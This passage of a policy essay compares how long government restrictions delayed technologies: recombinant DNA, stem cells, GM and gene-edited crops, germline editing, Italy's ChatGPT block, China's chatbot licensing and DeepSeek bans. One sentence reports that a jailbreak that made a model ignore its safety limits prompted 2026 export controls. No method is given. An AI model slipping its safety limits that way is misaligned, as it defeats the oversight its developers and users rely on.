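The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, turned the scheme into official guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines required some experiments to use bacteria so weak that only one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none became law. The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, tried without permission to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA. He lost some of his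 funding and had trouble getting new grants for three years.

### What the guidelines delayed

NIH rules delayed one experiment at the University of California, San Francisco, by roughly two to three months. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes how Axel Ullrich copied the rat insulin gene in early 1977 using a carrier molecule that an NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. Ullrich learned of the mistake on 1 March and destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. He then repeated the work with a different carrier, which the NIH certified on 18 April, and his laboratory announced the result on 23 May.

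Researchers working with human genes faced larger obstacles. Walter Gilbert of Harvard took his team to a British germ warfare laboratory for the strictest level of containment. They spent a month there trying and failing to make human insulin in bacteria, he recalled in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed to suspend some experiments for several months while a citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, studied the risks. The city council let the work resume in February 1977 under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's, as Time's *Doomsday* reported.

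As experience grew, the NIH relaxed its guidelines. In January 1980 it lowered the requirements for some experiments with the bacterial strain used in about 80% of all studies, according to a Congressional Research Service brief (1982). The ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee delayed the research by two or three years at most. He served three terms on that committee, which may have biased him in its favor, and he doesn't explain how he reached the figure. But the dates support his estimate. Most work stopped for seven months, the strictest rules applied for about three years after July 1976, and American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria in 1982.

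Walters wrote this in the foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time. Fredrickson was less forgiving in his own preface, where he complained that the Asilomar rules severely limited experiments and so made it harder to find out how dangerous the experiments were. He also estimated that recombinant DNA took up at least half of his time from 1976 to 1978.

This delay of two or three years also differs from the others in this history. Scientists in all the leading countries paused together, and their governments later relaxed the rules at about the same time. The pause slowed the world frontier, so no country fell far behind another.

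### American limits on stem cell funding

The United States acted alone on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. Extracting them meant destroying embryos, which many Americans opposed. Since 1995 Congress had forbidden federal funding for research that destroyed embryos, but in August 2000 the Clinton administration decided that federal grants could pay for work on cells that others had already extracted.

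On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. (A cell line is a population of cells that a laboratory keeps growing from one original source.) President Barack Obama lifted the limit on 9 March 2009. In the meantime, private donors, companies and states could still pay for work on new lines, but a laboratory that also received federal money had to keep that work physically separate from its federally funded work. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the older lines that federal money could support.

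To estimate what American scientists would have achieved without the limit, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used the difference-in-differences method. They took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted the later papers that cited them, as a measure of how much research built on them. They made the same count for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American scientists had pioneered both fields around 1998, but the funding limit affected only one. The comparison amounts to:

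effect = (growth in US stem cell citations / growth in foreign ones) / (growth in US RNA interference citations / growth in foreign ones)

Suppose American citations to the stem cell papers doubled while foreign ones quadrupled, and citations to the other field tripled everywhere. The effect would be 0.5, meaning American stem cell research was half as large as expected.

Furman and colleagues estimate the overall American shortfall at 35 to 40%. It was 59% in 2002 and 2003 but only 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 the difference from other countries was no longer statistically significant. The shortfall had already reached 51% in 2001, which is hard to attribute to a policy announced that August, since papers take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues attribute this early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration froze grant applications that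 scientists had already submitted.

Private money and foreign partners did most to start the recovery. Researchers at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those elsewhere did not. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001. State grants came later, starting with New Jersey's in December 2005, but by 2007 the states were spending $250 million a year, nearly three times what the NIH spent on this research in 2008.

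A later study found that restrictions had no significant effect on the total amount of American research on human embryonic stem cells. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted 1,847 papers on these cells from 1999 to 2010. American researchers contributed to 34% of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference.

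The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues also saw an early lag, but laboratories worldwide published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after Thomson's discovery. Even a large percentage shortfall in those years meant few missing papers, too few to change the decade's total much. The 16 papers in the earlier study attracted about 500 citations a year on average, so the citing papers probably included many that were not stem cell experiments.

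American stem cell research as a whole was therefore about two to three years behind in the early 2000s and had caught up by about 2007. But a laboratory that depended on federal grants and needed new cell lines could have waited seven and a half years for them. Countries that restricted the research itself, such as Germany and Italy, did worse. Together they produced 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28% of other stem cell papers.

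Withholding money also meant giving up influence. Cook-Deegan describes the same problem with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors create embryos outside the body. The federal government stopped considering grants for IVF research in 1980, when it let the required review board lapse. Private clinics carried on, funded by their patients, and officials could not control or even monitor what they did.

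The NIH tightened its stem cell rules again in January 2026, when it stopped approving new embryonic lines while considering whether other kinds of cells could replace them. According to AABB's *NIH Pauses New hESC Registry Submissions, Seeks Input on Alternative Biotechnologies* (2026), scientists can still use federal grants to study 503 approved lines. This pause should therefore have much less effect than the 2001 limit.

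### Europe's missing crops

European governments have kept most genetically modified (GM) crops out of their fields since the late 1990s. Breeders make these crops by adding genes, often from another species. The most common types survive a weedkiller or produce their own insecticide. Between October 1998 and May 2004, the European Union approved no new GM crops. No law required this moratorium, but five governments, including those of France and Italy, announced in June 1999 that they would block approvals until Europe had rules for labelling GM food and tracing it through the supply chain.

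The labelling rules came in 2003, and the European Commission ended the moratorium the next year by approving a type of sweetcorn for import. This made little difference to European farmers. The only GM crop they grow in any quantity is an insect-resistant maize that the EU had approved in 1998, before the moratorium. In 2013 they planted it on about 148,000 hectares, less than 2% of the EU's maize land, and the area has since shrunk. In 2015 the EU let governments ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and 19 of the 28 member states opted out for all or part of their territory.

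Farmers in the Americas adopted GM crops quickly. Weedkiller-tolerant varieties covered 17% of US soybean land in 1997, 68% in 2001 and more than 90% by the 2010s. Argentine farmers adopted them at least as fast. By 2019 farmers worldwide were growing GM crops on about 190 million hectares, more than 80% of them in the Americas. Insect-resistant maize covered 8% of US maize land in 1997, a larger share than it has ever covered in the EU as a whole.

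Some of that lag would exist without any restriction, because the caterpillars that this maize kills do little damage in northern Europe. In Spain, where the pest is common and the government allows the crop, about 30% of maize was GM in 2013. French farmers were also starting to adopt it, roughly quadrupling their GM area to more than 20,000 hectares in 2007, but France banned the crop in early 2008. Growers in its southern maize regions have waited about 18 years so far, almost entirely because of policy. For weedkiller-tolerant soybeans and maize, which no EU farmer may plant, the delay is probably 20 years or more.

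These figures apply only to growing the crops. Europe imports about 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, mostly GM, to feed its animals. Shops don't have to label meat and milk from animals fed on GM crops. Europeans have thus been eating the products of GM farming for decades, though their own farmers have not been allowed to compete for most of the business.

### What farmers and children lost

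*The Impact of the EU Regulatory Constraint of Transgenic Crops on Farm Income* (Park et al., 2011) estimated that European farmers were missing out on €443 million to €929 million a year. Even the higher figure is less than half a percent of the value of European farm output. The estimate assumes that farmers could have sold GM harvests without trouble, which is plausible for animal feed but doubtful for food.

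Gains elsewhere have been larger. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies and found that the crops had raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68% on average. The gains were higher in developing countries, where farmers had fewer other ways to control pests, so the averages would overstate Europe's loss. Farmers who adopt new seed early may also be better farmers, and not all the studies could correct for this. The American National Academies of Sciences reviewed national statistics in 2016 and saw no sign that GM crops had made yields rise faster than before.

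The most serious claim of harm from these restrictions concerns golden rice. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced it in 2000, after adding genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow the rice, but a court revoked the permit in 2024.

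*The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) calculated that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life in a decade because of the delay in approving Golden Rice. It also calculated that, given the expected health benefits, waiting would have looked reasonable to the Indian government only if the drawbacks of approval seemed to amount to at least $199 million a year.

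Golden rice was not ready for use in the early 2000s, though this calculation assumes it was. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one came only in 2005. Breeders then had to cross the new genes into varieties that farmers wanted to plant. Stone and Glover (2017) argue in *Disembedding Grain* that disappointing yields in field trials explain much of the wait. When Indian scientists bred one version of the trait into a popular local variety, the plants were stunted and had pale leaves. Families might also have rejected yellow rice, and children can get vitamin A from capsules that cost a few cents.

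Regulation therefore can't account for all of the 1.4 million years. But strict rules also slowed the breeding, since researchers needed permits for field trials and had to choose a single genetic version to take through an expensive approval process. In the Philippines, developers applied in 2017 for permission to use the rice as food, and farmers couldn't grow it until four years later. Regulation probably delayed the rice there by several years, and the court's decision is now adding to the delay.

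### New rules for gene-edited plants

Gene editing lets breeders change a plant's DNA at a chosen place without leaving foreign genes behind. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants fell under the same law as GM crops, which made them almost impossible to sell in Europe. American regulators had already decided not to apply their GM rules to many such plants, and a company in Minnesota began selling oil from gene-edited soybeans in 2019.

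The EU is now easing its rules for some edited plants. The European Parliament approved a new regulation on 17 June 2026, and it came into force on 16 July, according to Brunton's *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants* (2026). Plants with a few changes that could also have come from conventional breeding will follow a simpler procedure, while all other edited plants will stay under the GM rules, according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. OFI Magazine's *European Parliament passes landmark new genomic techniques regulation* reports that the same division will apply to imports.

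Officials have two years to work out the details before most of the regulation applies. If the first plants reach European fields in 2028, they will be about nine years behind the American soybeans. Policy explains most of this lag. But few gene-edited crops have become commercially important anywhere, so European farmers have lost much less than they did with GM crops.

### Changing human heredity

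Many governments have long forbidden doctors to make genetic changes to embryos, eggs or sperm that the resulting child could pass on. Cook-Deegan writes that by 1997 Germany had made this a crime, and Britain licensed embryo research but granted no licences for genetic changes. The NIH committee that reviewed gene therapy declined to consider proposals for such changes. Its position did not bind private clinics, and Cook-Deegan had heard of a pregnancy in which doctors were already trying to prevent an inherited disease of the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy and carry a little DNA of their own.

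The rules became more important after 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for editing DNA. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) reviewed the policies of 96 countries and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. Since late 2015 the US Congress has also barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials that would start such a pregnancy. Without the agency's approval, no such trial can legally begin, even with private money.

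In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had safe ways to keep a father's HIV from reaching his children. A third child was born the following year. Chinese guidelines had forbidden pregnancies with edited embryos since 2003 but set no criminal penalty. He got around them with a forged ethics approval, and other people took blood tests in place of his patients. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans, and some objected in private, but none stopped him.

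The case showed that the rules did little to stop a determined scientist from acting in secret. An edited embryo looks like any other under a microscope, so a clinic can implant one unknowingly. The authorities acted only after He Jiankui made his work public, so quieter attempts could have gone unnoticed.

Punishment was more effective. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and in December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan (about $430,000). China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021. As of 2025, the three children from his experiment were the only people publicly known to have been born from embryos edited in this way.

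It is hard to say how many years of use these prohibitions have prevented. He Jiankui proved in 2018 that an edited embryo could become a living child, so the delay is at most about eight years. It is probably much shorter, because the technique was not safe enough for responsible doctors to offer. The twins' cells did not all carry the same changes, and none of the changes exactly matched the natural mutation He wanted to copy. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can also have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one.

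### Why the restrictions lasted

Governments found genetically modified (GM) crops and fertility treatment easier to control than encryption software, which anyone could copy in seconds. Farmers need land, a growing season and a buyer. EU law requires member states to register where GM crops grow, and grain merchants can check a load with a cheap test strip. Fertility treatment depends on trained embryologists and licensed doctors, who could lose their careers for breaking the rules. University researchers depend on grants and on journals that ask for proof of ethical approval.

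Low demand also helped the restrictions last. GM crops mainly saved farmers money or work, and shoppers saw little benefit. European supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own brands around 1999, partly to avoid labelling them. A French farmer who broke the ban on GM maize would have risked a fine to grow a crop that many food companies refused to buy.

EU rules gave countries that export food to Europe a reason to keep GM seed out of their fields. Food sold in the EU needs a label if more than 0.9% of an ingredient comes from an approved GM crop, and unapproved GM crops are generally illegal there. In 2002 Zambia refused American maize during a food shortage, partly because its leaders feared that farmers would plant the grain and endanger exports to Europe.

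Restrictions on GM crops failed where farmers badly wanted the seed, even though the crops were visible. A Brazilian court blocked GM soybeans in 1998, but farmers in the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul smuggled seed from Argentina and saved part of each harvest to replant. By 2003 most of the state's soybeans were GM, and the government legalised their sale because destroying the crop was not realistic. In 2001, Indian officials discovered unapproved insect-resistant cotton growing on thousands of hectares in Gujarat. They ordered the plants burned, but most of the cotton had already reached the market, and in March 2002 India approved its first GM cotton.

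## What happened when governments blocked AI services?

A chatbot runs on its owner's servers, so the owner can withdraw it from a whole country within hours. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for four weeks in April 2023, after an order from the privacy regulator. The interruption probably had almost no lasting effect on how many Italians use AI. China keeps out the leading foreign chatbots and licenses domestic ones. Its licensing rules probably delayed public access by three to six months in 2023, but by mid-2025 people in China were using chatbots about as widely as Europeans and Americans.

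### The Italian order

ChatGPT was less than four months old when a fault on 20 March 2023 exposed some users' conversations and payment details. On 30 March the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. According to CR-online's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, the Garante objected mainly that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, did not check whether users were children, and had no legal basis for using personal data on such a scale to train a model.

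A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI itself cut off users in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. Italian networks did not have to filter anything, and users could regain access with a VPN.

OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine demands, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by the end of the month. The demands included explaining how it used personal data in training, letting people object to that use, and asking users their age. They mostly required new notices, forms and settings. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

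The legal case lasted much longer than the block. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court ruled only on jurisdiction, not on whether OpenAI had broken the law, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm explains in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026).

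### Did programmers get less done?

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported the best-known finding about the block, that it halved the output of Italian programmers for two days. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* followed 8,193 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and used difference-in-differences to compare those in Italy with those in Austria and France.

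"Output" here means a release, a version of a program that its developer publishes for others to download. On an average day, only about 2.4% of the users who listed an organisation on their profile published one. On the first Monday and Tuesday of the block, this share fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about 50%, in Italy relative to the other countries. The 95% confidence interval is very wide, from a fall of roughly 10% to one of 90%.

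Total activity by the same users did not fall, and users without an organisation published as many releases as before. Of the eight effects Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated for those two days, only this one was statistically significant. With eight independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about a third. From Wednesday on, they found no effect.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that Italians quickly looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Over the week, the number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9%. They suggest that programmers published less because they were busy restoring their access. The timing fits, but the data do not show whether the people searching for VPNs were the programmers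 who had stopped publishing.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the paper a year later. The new version covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison countries, and compares four working days before the block with four during it. Its main measures are also broader, covering whether a user did any of several kinds of productive work on a given day rather than releases alone. Users did such work on about 23% of days.

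The block had no significant effect on overall output by these measures. The estimate makes an average fall of more than about 4% unlikely. Users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later were about 8% more likely to do productive work on a given day, and had more of their proposed changes accepted by project owners. Experienced users closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks), though the evidence for this is weaker.

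Beginners may have gained from losing ChatGPT because its advice was often bad. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and people overlooked the mistakes 39% of the time. They also consider whether the chatbot was simply a distraction. They can't tell from their data whether either explanation is right, because GitHub does not record who was using ChatGPT.

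The 50% figure therefore needs context when quoted. It covers only some of the users, over two days, in one rare event, and the paper's authors have since replaced the paper.

### A longer study finds a loss

Four days may be too short to see how a tool affects software projects that take weeks. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, four weeks during it and four weeks after. They matched Italians with similar users elsewhere and counted new projects, saved changes to code and proposals to change other people's code.

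Italian users' output fell by 6.4% while ChatGPT was blocked and then returned to normal. They also started using 8.4% fewer new programming languages, although this result is only weakly significant. Among the newest quarter of accounts, output fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced users' output did not change significantly.

| Study | Developers | Period compared | All developers | Newer accounts |
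|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 8,193 | Two working days before and two during | Releases down 50% among users with an organisation; total activity unchanged | No significant change in releases |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Four working days before and four during | No significant change in output | 8% more likely to do productive work on a given day |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | Eight weeks before and four weeks during | Output down 6.4% | Output down 15.2% |

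The two later studies contradict each other about beginners. The length of the period studied does not fully explain this, because Bonabi and colleagues found a fall of about 8% in overall output in the first week. The studies also used different measures. Bonabi and colleagues counted every action, about 90% of which were saved changes to code, so someone who saved the same work in fewer steps would look less productive. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly checked whether a person had done anything that day, which would miss a programmer who worked every day but did less.

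The studies also disagree about which other AI tools Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues show that neither had launched in Europe. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code, remained available. Output fell about as much in programming languages that Copilot supported as in those it did not, so few people seem to have switched to it.

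Bonabi and colleagues are less convincing about VPNs. They analyzed the first week separately, assuming that few people had found a way around the block by then, but VPN searches had jumped on the first working day. If many programmers kept their access, those who lost it must have suffered more than the averages suggest.

The most reasonable reading of the three papers is a loss of a few percent over the month. It is still unclear whether beginners gained or lost.

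### Stock prices and analysts

Investors seemed to react much more strongly than programmers. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe. They treated companies in information and professional services as highly exposed to AI, because chatbots could help with many of their tasks. During the block, shares in exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse than the comparison predicted. Shares in smaller and younger companies also did worse than those in larger and older ones. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction.

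A four-week interruption cannot by itself justify a 9% fall in a company's value. If a share costs 15 times yearly profit, even a company that earned nothing for four weeks should have lost only about 0.5% of its value. Share prices did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the block damaged confidence in the future of such companies in Italy. Investors may well have feared stricter regulation, but because the estimate gives large companies more weight, other news about a few of them could also have caused some of the gap.

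Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues' evidence on financial analysts reflects use of the tool more directly. They compared analysts based in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian companies, so news about a company would affect both groups. The Italian group became 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast in a given month. The published article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), adds that forecasts became less accurate and that domestic analysts' reports showed fewer signs of AI-written text. The drop in those signs suggests that many analysts had been using ChatGPT and did not find a way around the block.

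### How long was the delay in Italy?

Italy's 2023 block delayed Italians' use of ChatGPT by four weeks at most, and by less for anyone with a VPN. In 2025, about 20% of Italians had used generative AI, compared with about 33% of people across the European Union, according to Eurostat. A four-week block two years earlier can't explain a gap that large.

All these studies cover a brief block on one service that people had used for four months at most. The models were also far weaker than those of late 2026. A block of the same length would probably do more harm now, because people can hand over more of their work to AI. A block on every good model would also leave them with no substitute. The Italian estimates can't show how much greater the harm would be in either case.

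### China licenses its own chatbots

China never had a period of unrestricted access to ChatGPT like Italy's first four months with it. OpenAI does not offer the service in China, and the state's filters block its website, so removing the filters alone would not give Chinese users accounts. The government lets the public use domestic chatbots if their makers get approval.

Under rules that took effect on 15 August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it releases a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Under a technical standard from early 2024, companies should test their models with at least 2,000 questions, and a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions the company has marked as off limits. The rules do not cover models used only internally or for research, so they restrict public release much more than development.

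The search company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, but most people had to join a waiting list. Baidu opened it to everyone on 31 August, once regulators had approved it and several competitors. This was five and a half months after the presentation and nine months after ChatGPT's release. Baidu might have needed some of that time anyway to improve the product and find enough computing power, so a fair estimate is that licensing delayed the release by three to six months.

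Delay is harder to find in the number of people who use AI. The China Internet Network Information Center, which publishes the official figures, counted 249 million users of generative AI in December 2024 (17.7% of the population) and 515 million by June 2025 (36.5%). In surveys by the Pew Research Center, 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT by July 2023 and 34% by early March 2025. On these figures, China reached 18% about 17 months after the United States, but reached 34% only about three months after. The true lag is probably somewhat longer, because Pew asked only about ChatGPT and some Americans used other chatbots.

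Chinese use doubled in the first half of 2025 while the licensing rules stayed in place, so the rules cannot have been the main obstacle in 2024. The products had improved by then. In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that roughly matched one OpenAI had previewed four months earlier, and other Chinese companies soon built it into their search and messaging apps. American export controls on chips may have slowed earlier Chinese models and so caused part of the 17-month lag.

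By mid-2025, licensing therefore seems to have been doing little to delay overall use. The drawbacks for Chinese users are that they can't easily choose a foreign model when it is better, and that domestic chatbots avoid the political subjects the state censors elsewhere on the internet.

### Blocks on DeepSeek

When DeepSeek's app became popular abroad, regulators worried because it stored users' data in China. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January 2025, after DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads on 15 February at the regulator's suggestion and resumed them on 28 April, ten weeks later. Koreans who already had the app could keep using it. Other governments,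 including those of Australia and Taiwan, banned it only from official devices.

Nobody seems to have measured what these restrictions did to people's work, but the effect was probably very small. ChatGPT and other chatbots were still available in all these countries. R1 was also an open-weight model, so anyone could download it and run it on their own computers, and Microsoft was offering it through its cloud service nine days after its release. People could therefore use DeepSeek's technology without sending their data to China.

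### Restrictions in 2026

In June 2026 the American government's export controls interrupted access to Anthropic's new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were among the most capable in existence. The company shut down access to both on 12 June. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology blog Techdirt, reports that a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety limits, prompted the controls. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, after 19 days. Fable 5 had come out only shortly before the shutdown, so few customers can have depended on it as Italian programmers may have depended on ChatGPT.

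Sweden's restriction applies only to officials. Since 26 October 2026, staff at the Government Offices have been unable to open ChatGPT or Claude directly on their work computers, as InternetUA reports in *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026). The offices had already blocked DeepSeek. Their head of digitalisation said that using AI from companies without a formal agreement could harm information security. Staff may still use Microsoft's Copilot, and some can reach ChatGPT and Claude through an internal platform. The tax agency has imposed a similar block. These rules mainly change which supplier officials use, so they should delay the use of AI in government very little.

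American states could go further and restrict the public's use of AI. Florida has sued OpenAI. *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026) points out that states already have the power to limit who can use AI, what it can do and where people can use it.

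## Why did some restrictions last for decades and others for days?

Governments delayed a technology by ten years or more when they objected to the use itself and controlled something its users needed, such as a transmitter or a network gateway. When either condition was missing, the delay was usually five years or less.

The table lists the cases roughly from the longest delay to the shortest. The last column rates how reliable each delay estimate is. "So far" marks restrictions still in force.

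| Technology | Country | Raw lag | Delay credited to the policy | Main cost | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing in Arabic script | Ottoman Empire | 277 years | Under 140 years, probably not zero | Fewer books and readers | Low |
| Genetically modified (GM) crops | European Union | Over 25 years | 18 to over 20 years so far | €443–929 million a year in farm income | High |
| Internet | North Korea | About 20 years | 10–20 years so far | Isolation from outside information | High |
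| Television | South Africa | 40 years | 15–18 years | Most of a generation without the medium | High |
| Copiers for the public | Soviet Union | About 20 years | 10–20 years | Researchers' time | Medium |
| Twitter and similar services | China | 17 years for Twitter | Up to 17 years so far for the service, almost none for its functions | Less foreign news | Medium |
| Gene-edited crops | European Union | About 9 years by 2028 | Most of the 9 years | Small so far | Medium |
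| Internet | Myanmar | 5–8 years in 2010 | 4–7 years | Almost a year of use per person | Medium |
| Internet | Cuba | 4–8 years in 2015 | 2–6 years | Expensive, limited access | Low |
| Microcomputers | Brazil | 3–5 years | Slightly under 3–5 years | About 20% of buyers' spending | Medium |
| Golden rice | Philippines | None (first to approve it) | Several years | Illness and deaths among children | Low |
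| Commercial drones | India | Over 2 years | 2–5 years | Lost business | Medium |
| Encryption in everyday software | United States | Not measured | 2–5 years | Security flaws that lasted until 2015 | Low |
| Strong encryption | France | About 7 years in 2010 | 2–4 years | Exposure to spying | Medium |
| Commercial drones | United States | Over 2 years | 2–3 years | Lost business | Low |
| Internet | Saudi Arabia | 3 years in 2000 | 2–3 years | Expensive calls abroad | Medium |
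| Embryonic stem cell research | United States | 2–3 years | 2–3 years | Fewer early papers | Medium |
| Recombinant DNA research | Worldwide | None | 2–3 years at most | Later results | Medium |
| Computers | Soviet Union | 5–10 years or more | 1–3 years | Lower productivity | Low |
| Edited human embryos | Many countries | None | Under 8 years, probably far less | Few lost treatments | Low |
| New foreign drones | United States | Up to 1 year | Up to 1 year so far | Higher costs for police | Medium |
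| Chatbots | China | 17 months, later 3 | 3–6 months | Less choice, censored answers | Medium |
| Internet access | Iran, 2026 | None | 95–108 days of lost access | Lost jobs and businesses | High |
| Mobile internet | Russia | None | Repeated interruptions since May 2025 | Less use of phones | Low |
| New DeepSeek downloads | South Korea | 10 weeks | 10 weeks at most | Very small | High |
| ChatGPT | Italy | 4 weeks | 4 weeks at most | A few percent of programmers' output | Medium |
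| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | United States (export controls) | 19 days | 19 days | Brief loss of access | High |

### Technologies spread slowly even without bans

Long lags are normal for older technologies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates that countries adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. An earlier version (2008) gives 47 years and explains the method in detail.

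Few countries recorded when they first used a steamship or a telephone, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how use of the technology later grew. In their model, growth is fastest just after adoption and then slows, so a country where growth is still slowing sharply must have started recently. Comin and Hobijn estimated that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. They discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise.

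The type of technology mattered more than the country. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries explained 18%. Any contrast between the Ottoman press and an Italian chatbot therefore mostly reflects differences between the two technologies, regardless of what the two governments did.

Adoption lags have also become shorter. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopt a technology about 4.3 years faster if it was invented ten years later, and that this trend began long before computers. Newer estimates by Fink and colleagues broadly agree, with an average lag of 51 years for the telephone and 14 for the mobile phone. There are exceptions, such as solar power at 56 years.

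Old restrictions were easier to keep because technologies spread more slowly. When neighbouring countries also lacked a technology, people at home had little reason to complain. South Africa's government could put off television for years before the country looked unusual. People now notice a blocked chatbot at once, because users elsewhere already have it. The same policies probably could not delay a technology for as long today as they did in earlier centuries. But age alone does not explain the differences in the table, since Europe's restrictions on GM crops and North Korea's on the internet are recent but have lasted a long time.

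### Which explanations fit the cases?

Restrictions often fail when people can easily hide or copy the product. French users could download encryption software, whereas nobody in South Africa could secretly build a national television network. GM soybeans in Brazil don't fit this explanation, since farmers grew smuggled seed in plain view, and being able to see a banned product helps officials only if they are willing to destroy it.

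A restriction is easy to impose when there is only one supplier, but it won't necessarily last. The authorities in South Africa and Italy each had only one organisation to deal with, yet South Africans waited years for television, while Italians had ChatGPT back within a month.

A good domestic substitute lets a restriction last because users lose less. Chinese websites had this effect, but Brazilian computers did not, since they were worse and more expensive than smuggled ones. Substitutes can also create opposition to a new product. South Africa's Afrikaans newspapers, for example, stood to lose advertising to television. *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) studied 20 technologies in 23 countries and found that institutions affecting how easily a technology could be blocked had a larger effect when it competed with a close predecessor. The paper concludes that lobbies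 are an important barrier to adoption.

Weak demand helped keep GM crops out of Europe, where many food companies refused to buy them. But strong demand does not always end a restriction. Many people in Myanmar must have wanted phones long before the generals let prices fall.

Who would gain from the technology also matters. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary by a research group that studies AI, covers nuclear power, cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, and testing vaccines on deliberately infected volunteers. Each could have been worth billions of dollars or more, but much of the benefit would have gone to the general public. It is unclear whether any company or government passed up a large gain of its own. Golden rice has a similar problem, because the children who need it most cannot lobby for it.

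A technology's military value predicts little about how long restrictions on it lasted. India let companies make military drones while it banned private flights, and Soviet weapons designers had first claim on good components. In both countries the armed forces got the technology before the public did. France controlled encryption because it considered it a military technology.

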